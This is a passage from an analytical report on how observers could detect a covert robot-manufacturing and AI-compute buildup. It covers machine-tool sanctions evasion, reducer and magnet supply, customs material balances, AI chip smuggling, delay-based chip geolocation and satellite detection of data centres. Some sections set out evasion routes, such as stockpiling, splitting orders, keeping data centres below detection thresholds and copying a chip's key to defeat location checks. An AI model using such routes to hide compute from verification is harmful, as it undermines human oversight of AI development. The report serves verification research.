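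The public learned of the machining centres about two years after the contract and a year and a half after delivery. By then the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, had estimated that Russia's output of Iskander-M missiles rose from 250 in 2023 to 700 in 2024. Western and Ukrainian intelligence agencies may have known much earlier. In October 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence published a list of 30 foreign machines and instruments at Russian missile makers, including a Chinese five-axis machining centre at Votkinsk, the news site h.ua (2026) reported. Seventeen of the 30 came from outside China, according to *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026). A machine tool can work for decades, so some of the 30 may have arrived long before the sanctions.

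Other exposures took longer. Russia imported about €27.5 million of machine tools from the Serbian maker Grindex between March 2022 and March 2025, and some of them reached defence firms. A joint investigation led by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported this in November 2026, according to The Insider's *Serbian manufacturer Grindex supplied Russia with €27.5 million in machine tools* (2026). That was 20 months after the last recorded imports and more than four and a half years after the first. The German newspaper *Die Zeit* needed internal documents and letters to show that the German-Chinese firm Priminer had kept supplying Russian arms makers with machines, many of them with Siemens controls. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) summarised the newspaper's findings in September 2026.

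*Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* (Yurchenko, 2026) uses leaked documents to identify more than 50 Russian defence companies with German, Swiss or Swedish machines. A Swiss-linked service company in Russia had found them spare parts throughout the war, which kept older machines working. Spare parts are much easier to hide than machines, because a parcel of machine-tool bearings looks like any other parcel of bearings.

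*War Machine* (2024), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, identified two main ways around the sanctions on machine tools for Russia. Brokers in countries such as China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy machines, often second-hand, and send them on. Russian subsidiaries of foreign manufacturers also keep obtaining their parent companies' products. *Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026) found 27 European companies whose subsidiaries still supplied the Russian arms industry in some way. Their combined turnover from 2022 to 2025 exceeded €1.6 billion, though this includes sales to civilian customers.

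Journalists from VSquare (2026) and its partners tested a broker's route by trying to bring a Polish machine tool to Russia through a Turkish intermediary, and concluded that getting around the sanctions was simple. Such a test can be quick, but it shows only that a route is open, not how many machines have used it.

These cases probably make exposure look easier than it would be for a covert robot programme. They include only trade that somebody discovered, and Ukraine's journalists and spies have strong reasons to look for Russian imports. The imports also broke the laws of the suppliers' countries or the sanctions of other countries, so finding even one machine in an arms plant was news. A robot builder under no sanctions could order the same machines openly, and an analyst could report only that a company had bought a lot of equipment.

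### The gearboxes in a robot's joints

Imports of a part that every robot needs may identify robot production better than imports of machine tools, which many other industries also use. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each robot component with the number each robot uses. They found that cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful, and that the scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers.

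Humanoid robots use three types of reducer. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, go into heavily loaded joints such as the hips and thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, or harmonic reducers, fit into wrists and fingers because they transmit motion through a thin gear that flexes as it turns.

Denain and Rivière put world output at about 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain wave reducers a year. At six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per robot, this would be enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids, assuming no other buyers got any. The next-scarcest parts, torque sensors and precise position encoders, would limit output to about 1.25 million. The limits would be lower for robots with nimble hands. Designs like Tesla's current Optimus, which has about 50 actuators per hand, could triple the number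 of reducers per robot.

Japanese companies have long dominated the market for robot reducers, among them Nabtesco in cycloidal reducers and Harmonic Drive Systems in strain wave (harmonic) reducers. Chinese manufacturers are now undercutting them, partly because their suppliers and customers are in the same industrial clusters. Taiwan's Apex Dynamics, which makes planetary reducers, reported double-digit profit growth in the first half of 2026 (Liao, *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*, 2026). China's market for harmonic reducers will grow from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026, according to an estimate in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026).

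The reference case would need the following, assuming 12 strain wave reducers per robot, as Denain and Rivière's figures imply. The percentages are shares of current world output.

| Year | Robots made | Planetary | Cycloidal | Strain wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.6 million (20%) | 0.4 million (20%) | 1.2 million (10%) |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1.2 million (40%) | 0.8 million (40%) | 2.4 million (20%) |
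| 3 | 400,000 | 2.4 million (80%) | 1.6 million (80%) | 4.8 million (40%) |
| 4 | 800,000 | 4.8 million (160%) | 3.2 million (160%) | 9.6 million (80%) |

In its first year alone, the buildup would need about six times as many planetary reducers as all the humanoids made in 2025. Buying a fifth of world output would lengthen delivery times for other customers, and the makers would certainly notice. Purchases of strain wave reducers would be less conspicuous, because they would add only 10% to demand, and China's market is already expected to grow 26% in 2026.

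A builder could also buy early. Buying the first year's planetary reducers over the preceding four years would take only 5% of world output a year, but stockpiling would not cover the 2.4 million needed in the third year. Growth in the open market would help more. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If the programme's fourth year were 2030, it would need 40% of the world's planetary reducers instead of 160%. That share is still enormous, but by then ordinary robot makers would also be placing huge orders.

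### Would customs data catch the reducers?

If a builder outside China imported all its reducers, it would need 2.2 million in the first year. At an assumed $100 each, they would cost $220 million, about a hundredth of the 2025 gap between Chinese and Kyrgyz trade figures. They would be hard to identify by product code, because 8483 40 also covers ball screws and most industrial gearboxes, including those for conveyor belts and wind turbines. A country that already imported billions of dollars of such goods could import the first year's reducers without an obvious change in its trade figures.

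If imports doubled every year, the growth would eventually show in trade figures, unless the builder spread its purchases among several countries and customs codes. Price changes could also distort the figures. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* warns that trade data measured in dollars may overstate the growth of smuggling if sanctions push prices up, though it describes the effect as minor in Russia's case. For robot parts, dollar values would probably understate growth, because the parts are getting cheaper. If prices fell by a fifth each year and the number of imported reducers doubled, their total value would rise by only 60%. Weight, which customs officials also record, would be a better measure.

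A builder in China could buy from local suppliers and leave no customs record. Even outside China, many robot makers are bringing parts production in-house, according to Shen (2026), *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem*. In such cases, an analyst would need a *material balance*, which compares known supplies with known uses to find what is unaccounted for.

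For example, suppose a country makes 500,000 planetary reducers in a year, imports 100,000 and exports 200,000, leaving 400,000. Its known makers of robot arms, machine tools and packaging machines use 320,000, and warehouse stocks grow by 20,000. The other 60,000 are unaccounted for, which would be enough for 10,000 humanoid robots at six each. If the production figure could be off by 10% either way, the unaccounted-for total could be from 10,000 to 110,000, enough for about 1,700 to 18,000 robots.

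Mirror statistics can supply the imports and exports in this sum, but production and domestic sales figures have to come from the manufacturers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest an agreement under which governments would track who makes robots and robot parts and where these go, which would give early warning of automation. Inspectors would get high-level financial data that companies normally keep private and would occasionally visit sites. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within one or two years. Their proposal is brief and does not specify which components to watch, but reducers would be an obvious choice because a few companies make most of them.

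The high rating is based on the assumption that robots for economic use would be widespread and therefore easy to monitor, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that secret programmes would be harder to monitor. Monitoring would still help expose a secret programme, because reliable figures for declared robot makers would reduce the error in the balance. If a country refused to take part, analysts would have fewer methods, mainly remote ones such as the customs analysis that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends for tracking AI hardware and raw materials.

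A builder could avoid the reducer market by making its own reducers, but it would then need machines to cut and grind the gears. These machines have their own six-digit customs code, 8461 40, so they are easier to identify in import data than reducers. Car-parts suppliers also buy them, so a surge in imports would suggest a covert buildup only if ordinary demand did not explain it.

Manufacturing methods are also changing. At a Beijing conference in August 2026, the China head of the German parts maker Schaeffler said the company had switched from machining to stamping for one type of robot reducer (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robots aim for output of a million*). Stamping is faster and uses presses, which fall under heading 8462, the same heading as presses for car doors and saucepans.

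## Critical minerals and magnets

A builder that makes its own gearboxes and machine tools still needs metals, a few of which come from very few places. In theory, an observer could watch a handful of refineries instead of thousands of factories. But robots use only small amounts of these metals, so most countries' trade figures would not reveal a hidden programme for years.

### What robots need

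An electric motor turns because current in its copper coils pushes against a magnet. Most robot motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, usually with some praseodymium. These are among the strongest permanent magnets sold, so the motor in a robot's elbow can be small and light, which matters because the shoulder has to lift it. Heat weakens the magnets, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to those that will run hot. Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium are all rare earths, a group of 17 elements that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine, and hard to separate from one another.

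Copper goes into cables and transformers, and lithium into batteries. Gallium goes into chips that control the power supplied to motors, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared cameras.

Copper and lithium are poor indicators because the rest of the economy uses so much of them. If each humanoid contained 20 kilograms of copper, the 1.6 million robots made in the reference case's fifth year would need 32,000 tonnes, about 0.1% of world consumption. At two kilowatt-hours each, their batteries would hold 3.2 gigawatt-hours. World battery demand grew by more than 35% in 2025 and passed 1,500 gigawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), so ordinary demand grew by that amount about every three days. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which is separate from the IAEA and its nuclear inspectors.)

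Gallium is also a poor indicator, because the robots would use too little of it, so magnets are the remaining candidate. A gallium nitride transistor is a film a few thousandths of a millimetre thick on a silicon chip. Even a few hundred of them in one robot would contain well under a gram of gallium, so the first year's 100,000 robots would need less than 100 kilograms.

### Where the metals come from

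Miners crush rare earth ore and concentrate it, or wash the metals out of clay with chemicals. Refineries then separate the elements in long chains of tanks. Other plants turn the resulting oxides into metal, and press and bake powdered alloy into magnets. China's share grows at each stage. In 2024 it had 60% of mine output of the four magnet metals, 91% of refining and 94% of the sintered (baked) magnets that strong motors use, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*. It has recently refined more than 99% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, according to *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook to 2040* (2026) by the consultancy Adamas Intelligence.

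China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, according to *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Johnston, 2026). Its share of rare earth refining fell slightly that year as new plants opened in the United States and output rose in Malaysia. Refining of most other minerals became more concentrated. The IEA reports that the largest refining country's share, averaged across key energy minerals other than rare earths, rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and that China now has half the world's copper smelting capacity.

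### Magnets in the reference case

A Tesla Optimus humanoid has more than 40 motors, which together contain two to four kilograms of magnets, according to *2025 NdFeB Market* (2025) by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure-play IPO* gives just over 30 tonnes per 10,000 robots, or about three kilograms each. SMM also estimates that in 2025 China made about 330,000 tonnes of magnet blanks, the rough blocks that manufacturers cut into finished magnets. If that was 94% of world output, the total was about 350,000 tonnes.

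| Year | Robots made | Magnets at 3 kg each | Share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 300 t | 0.09% |
| 3 | 400,000 | 1,200 t | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 4,800 t | 1.4% |
| 7 | 6.4 million | 19,200 t | 5.5% |

Waste from cutting blanks to shape could raise these figures by half, and other machines would raise them further. An industrial robot uses about 20 kilograms of magnets on average, according to SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*. If one in ten of the programme's robots used that much, the average would rise from 3 to 4.7 kilograms.

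Ordinary demand varies by far more than the programme would need in its early years. In December 2025 China's magnet plants ran at 67.3% of capacity, down five percentage points from November. That implies output fell by about 2,100 tonnes in one month, whereas the programme would use 25 tonnes a month in its first year and 400 in its fifth.

Analysts also disagree about how many ordinary robots there are. SMM expects China to make about 868,200 industrial robots in 2026, 15% more than in 2025, which implies about 755,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière counted only 570,000 robotic arms worldwide that year. The two sources probably define a robot differently, but at 20 kilograms of magnets per robot, the difference of about 185,000 robots amounts to 3,700 tonnes of magnets, more than the programme would need in its fourth year.

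If analysts could account for world magnet use to within 5%, which seems optimistic, the programme's demand would exceed that margin in year seven, or in year eight if the ordinary market kept growing by 5% a year. By then the programme would have made more than 12 million robots. Its demand for gearboxes would reveal it much sooner, since by year four it would need 160% of current world output of planetary reducers but only 0.7% of magnet output.

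### What trade data have shown since the export controls

China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and on 3 December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. It announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them in November along with the 2024 ban. The wider rare earth controls are suspended until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The 2024 ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements still apply. China also still bans exports of dual-use goods to American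 military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Trade figures show the effects of such decisions quickly. China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. Nurmamat (2026), in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, reported a similar gap in gallium exports. These swings came from the seller's policy, but they could help hide a covert programme in a buying country. When licences arrive after a long delay, customers place large orders, so the programme's purchases would look like ordinary restocking.

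Antimony, a metal used in batteries, chips and flame retardants, has provided the best test of whether trade data can expose a hidden trade route. Robots need very little of it, but China was the main foreign supplier to the United States before its export ban. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by BNN Bloomberg as *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the whole of the previous three years. Chinese customs data showed that Thailand and Mexico had become two of the three largest buyers of Chinese antimony, though neither had been in the top ten in 2023.

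Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter. Mexico's reopened only in April 2025. The two countries are therefore very unlikely to have produced the extra oxides from their own ore. This allowed the reporters to conclude, without following any one shipment, that Chinese antimony was reaching America indirectly.

They also found 36 bills of lading, shipping documents that describe a cargo and name its sender and recipient. These showed that Thai Unipet, a Thai subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, sent at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer, Youngsun & Essen in Texas, had bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals before the ban.

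The bills did not necessarily show where the raw material came from, and they contained no specific evidence that Unipet had merely passed on Chinese goods. Unipet could have processed ore from elsewhere, although the timing and the family of companies involved make this unlikely for most of the trade. Two executives at American companies told Reuters that they had recently obtained restricted minerals from China, which supports the wider inference.

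The investigation appeared seven months after the ban, much sooner than most of the exposures of machine tools in Russian arms plants. But the American buyers were not breaking American law, so they had no reason to mislabel their imports. Reuters had to rely on a participant to learn about a more secretive trade. Levi Parker, the founder of Gallant Metals, said he obtained about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China. He said a shipping company sent it through another Asian country labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. He wanted 500 kilograms but feared larger shipments would attract attention.

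Parker's monthly supply would be enough for well over 200,000 robots if each needed less than a gram. Magnets would be harder to smuggle this way because the first year's robots would need 25 tonnes a month, roughly a full shipping container.

### A state with its own mines

Import data cannot reveal a programme supplied entirely from domestic sources. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* reports that in 2023 China produced 74 of the 77 mineral commodities the USGS tracks and led the world in 39 of them. The accompanying map data cover 932 mines and quarries and 1,506 processing plants, counting some more than once. A Chinese state programme could divert 300 tonnes of magnets from existing plants without opening a mine or placing a foreign order.

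An outside analyst could try a material balance instead. China made about 330,000 tonnes of magnet blanks in 2025 and exported 57,000 tonnes of magnets, which leaves roughly 273,000 tonnes for domestic use. A 5% error in that remainder would be almost 14,000 tonnes, enough for 4.5 million robots, which is more than the 3.1 million built in the first five years of the reference case.

The mining figures are no more reliable. Johnston's 270,000 tonnes for China is the government's production quota and excludes undocumented production, according to a footnote. The same table's estimate for Myanmar, where miners extract more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, is based on China's reported imports. So the baseline for both countries depends on what the Chinese authorities choose to publish.

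Chinese authorities know far more about the rare earth industry than they publish. They enforce the quotas with satellite and aerial photographs, video cameras, inspections and invoice checks, and since 2025 they have required companies to log all flows of rare earth products in a state database. A private Chinese company trying to hide a robot army from Beijing would struggle to obtain magnets unnoticed. Beijing, however, could leave its own programme out of the records, and foreign analysts would have no independent records to check them against.

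China is the most self-sufficient country, but others are becoming more so. The United States roughly doubled its output of refined rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, to an estimated 8,900 tonnes, but still imported two-thirds of what it used. Adamas Intelligence counts nearly 80,000 tonnes a year of magnet capacity operating or planned outside China for 2030. If companies build it all, a hidden programme in one of these countries could meet its own magnet needs through its fifth year with a small part of local production.

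### Stockpiles, scrap and substitutes

Stockpiling would hide purchases best, because magnets keep for years. The 3.1 million robots built in the first five years would need 9,300 tonnes of magnets. About 30% of that weight is rare earths, which would cost roughly $220 million as oxide at 2025 prices, less than the cost of many factories. If the builder bought the material evenly over the four years before production began, it would take less than 1% of world supply each year.

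A publicly declared stockpile could also help hide a covert buildup. The US government's plans for 2025 allowed it to buy up to 450 tonnes of magnet blocks, enough for 150,000 humanoid robots. In 2026 it announced Project Vault, a reserve of rare earths, lithium, nickel and other metals, according to USGS's *Value of US mineral production rose last year* (2026). Governments now have good reasons to hold such reserves, so a large purchase is now only weak evidence of what the buyer intends to make.

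Recycling adds metal that mine production figures don't include. China could produce more than 80,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide a year from magnet scrap by 2024, according to Argus Media's *China's recycled rare earth output falls in 2024*. Most scrap comes from cutting and grinding magnets, so manufacturers can recover it close to where they need it. If the recycling plants ran at full capacity, a 1% error in their output figures would represent enough oxide for about 2,300 tonnes of magnets, nearly all the programme's needs in year four.

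A builder could also use fewer rare earths. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry reduced the country's total demand by 30%, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. After April 2025 many magnet makers began replacing the restricted metals with holmium, which China then added to its October list. Motors without permanent magnets would not need rare earths, but they would need more copper, as Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* points out. They are also heavier for the same power, which hardly matters in a machine bolted to the floor but is a drawback in a walking robot because it has to carry its motors.

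Where records are missing, prices are unlikely to reveal the programme's purchases, because they would be a small part of the market. The rare earths in its first-year magnets would cost about $7 million, in a market worth $6.4 billion, and its share would still be under 2% in year five. Export controls have moved prices much more than that demand would. In spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

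The weight of imports is usually a better measure than their value, but it can also mislead. American imports of rare earth compounds and metals rose by 169% by weight in 2025, while their value fell from $168 million to $165 million because buyers switched to cheaper products. An analyst who looked only at weight would have seen what looked like a large buildup.

### Which importers would stand out

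Magnet imports are most informative for a country that has no rare earth industry and buys few magnets. China exported about 67 tonnes of rare earth magnets to Iran in 2025 and 746 tonnes to the whole Middle East, according to SMM. A programme in Iran that followed the reference case would need more than four times Iran's 2025 total in its first year. Spreading the orders among neighbouring countries would do little to hide them, because the regional total would still rise by 40%.

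Germany would be a much better hiding place. It imported nearly 11,000 tonnes of Chinese magnets in 2024, 24% more than the year before, even though Europe's electric car market was weak, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Record rare earth magnet exports from China in 2024*. The increase was about 2,100 tonnes, and the reference case would first add more than that in its fifth year.

Even a small importer could avoid the magnet statistics by buying finished motors, which are recorded under a separate customs heading, 8501, along with motors for pumps, fans and electric windows. China's suspended October rules would have made these purchases harder to hide from Beijing, because they required licences for parts containing Chinese rare earths, even parts made abroad. If China enforced them, its licensing officials would know much more about who was buying robot motors than any foreign customs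 service.

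## AI chips and data centres

A robot needs computer chips to work out which movements to make. A traditional welding arm needs little computing because it repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. A robot that has to find a part in a bin, grip it whichever way it lies and recover when the part slips needs an AI model to interpret its camera images and choose each movement. In the reference case, AI would also take over much of the planning that engineers and managers do in an ordinary factory, such as scheduling repairs and ordering supplies.

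### Chips in the robot and chips in the data centre

Some of the computing has to happen inside the robot. A walking robot may correct its balance several hundred times a second, which leaves a few milliseconds for each correction. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 500 kilometres away takes at least five milliseconds, not counting computing time. A robot that relied on this link to balance would also fall over whenever the connection dropped. The data centre can do slower work, such as planning a shift, solving unfamiliar problems and training new models on what the robots have recorded. Many robots can share the same powerful chips there.

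The chips inside the robots are a poor signature because they resemble those that carmakers buy in large numbers for driver assistance, and a few lorries could carry the first year's supply. AI chips are usually compared in *H100-equivalents*, where one is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. If each robot carried a tenth of that, the first year's robots would contain 10,000 H100-equivalents and the 3.1 million robots built by the end of year five would contain 310,000. But counts of AI chips usually include only those made for data centres, so they would miss the chips in the robots.

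The reference case's 100-megawatt data centre could hold roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or one for each robot at the end of the first year. The exact number depends mostly on how new the chips are. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 uses about 1.6 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, which would give about 62,000. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska site with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment. At that ratio, 100 megawatts would support 84,000, and at the ratio Epoch AI projects for the same site in late 2028, it would support 229,000.

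An outsider can look for the AI chips used in a covert buildup either by tracing them from the factories that make them or by searching for the building that houses them.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

AI chips can feasibly be counted because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to the study, a covert factory for the best AI chips is impossible for now because it would have to be so large and complex.

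The study uses Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a similar total. Of the other 4.5 million, the study attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. It estimates that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and uses that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

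A million chips would fill ten data centres like the one in the reference case. The limit also depends on the known owners still having the chips they bought, but some buyers have been fronts for smugglers.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling has grown since it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

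The estimate of chips smuggled into China combines two calculations. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and journalists, went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. It discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations and scales it up for undiscovered cases, giving about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, giving about 700,000. The results are fairly close, but both depend heavily on guesses. For example, the first assumes that outsiders have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. An earlier estimate by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, was 452,000.

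The largest case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers arrived there in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of all the chips did. The front company could not have stored or used that many servers, which should have been a warning sign. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the allegations became public.

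Journalists found a second case by comparing imports with inventory. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia's own list of hardware at the company's sites included about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

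Dealers inside China are easier to find because selling the banned chips is legal there. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A secret programme might buy from dealers who advertise this way.

### China's own chips

American officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Analysts generally compare its best chip of that year, the Ascend 910C, with the H100, so the reference case's data centre would take about half of that output. Other Chinese companies would get fewer chips, which would be hard to hide because the industry is short of them. But Huawei's output may well have grown since, and Beijing could send the chips to a state-owned cloud company without explaining what they were for.

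The programme would need a much smaller share of all the AI chips in China. If smuggled chips made up a third of the country's computing power, the total was about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the data centre would need 5% of that. The uncertainty in a foreign analyst's estimate of the total is far larger than 5%, since Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents.

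### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors could confirm where chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a remote method. Servers in known places send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light does in fibre.

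A smuggler can add delay to a chip's replies but cannot remove the delay caused by distance. A chip in Shanghai would need about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not appear to be near that server. But someone who extracted the chip's key could copy it to a device in Singapore, which could reply instead. The method therefore depends on how well the chip resists tampering.

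Chips on sale in late 2025 could not yet do this, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI that surpasses people. Existing chips would need new firmware, the software built into the hardware. Owners could refuse to install it, although manufacturers could bundle it with security updates that owners want. Scher and colleagues don't expect the protections in current chips to withstand a determined state.

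A hidden data centre could keep its chips off the internet. Their lack of contact would be a useful sign only if every chip had to report regularly, and even then the manufacturer would have to distinguish hidden chips from those that were broken, in storage or switched off.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

The second method is to look for the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure large AI data centres. Three features together distinguish these from warehouses and factories: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Chinese substations are often inside their own buildings, but the cables coming out are still visible.

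Cooling equipment matters most because its capacity has to match the power the chips use. An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling under the industry's usual conversion.

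The computers use somewhat less power than the cooling capacity, because power supplies and lights also give off heat. For companies such as Google, Epoch AI assumes that a whole site at its peak draws 1.2 times as much power as its computers. Since cooling capacity lies between the computers' power and the whole site's, the computers in the Omaha building can use between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

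The match at Omaha is better than usual. Going by the manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The model's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of those sites. Epoch AI expects the model's estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity about 80% of the time.

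Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size.

Estimating the number of chips in a data centre from its power requires knowing which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner was buying when the building opened. If the owner is secret, an analyst has to allow for everything from old chips to the newest, which could change the estimate by a factor of three or more.

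404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79%. The researchers find most sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, and then use images to study them. For example, they learned from a press report that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and recognised the buildings because they had seen an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft buildings in Ohio that they came across while looking for one of Meta's.

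### How small a data centre satellites can find

The AI researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to recognise data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Operators probably install cooling towers and large water-cooled plants only above about five to ten megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is very unusual. A one-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt one fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

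Ten megawatts is only a rough guide. It rests on one analysis, as the study acknowledges, and four misses are a small sample. A classifier that finds every large site may also flag many innocent buildings, which matters a great deal to anyone searching a whole country. The sites in the sample were not hidden, either. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a builder who prioritised secrecy could spread its chips out in a larger building.

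### When images contradict announcements

Satellite images are especially useful for checking a company's claims about a site it has announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that would have the same power capacity as the one in the reference case. Khazna, the company building it, announced 20 halls of five megawatts each on 100,000 square metres, five times the compact floor area assumed earlier for the reference case.

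Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed this. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows bare ground where part of the building would stand, and the steel looks nearly complete only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped. It had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, and in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

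Thermal images can also show whether a data centre has started running on schedule. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt hall with a reported start date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but thermal images showed that they were uniformly cold, so the hall was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and chose its own example, but a large data centre in operation would be very unlikely to have cold cooling units.

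In both cases construction was behind the announced schedule, whereas the people running a secret programme would want outsiders to think that less was happening than really was. Satellite images would reveal that too, but only at a site the analyst was already watching. The federation's study concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. They are also less useful for monitoring a finished building, which changes little from outside. The best time to look is during construction, when the roof is still off and analysts may be able to tell from the foundations how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

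### Large sites or many small ones

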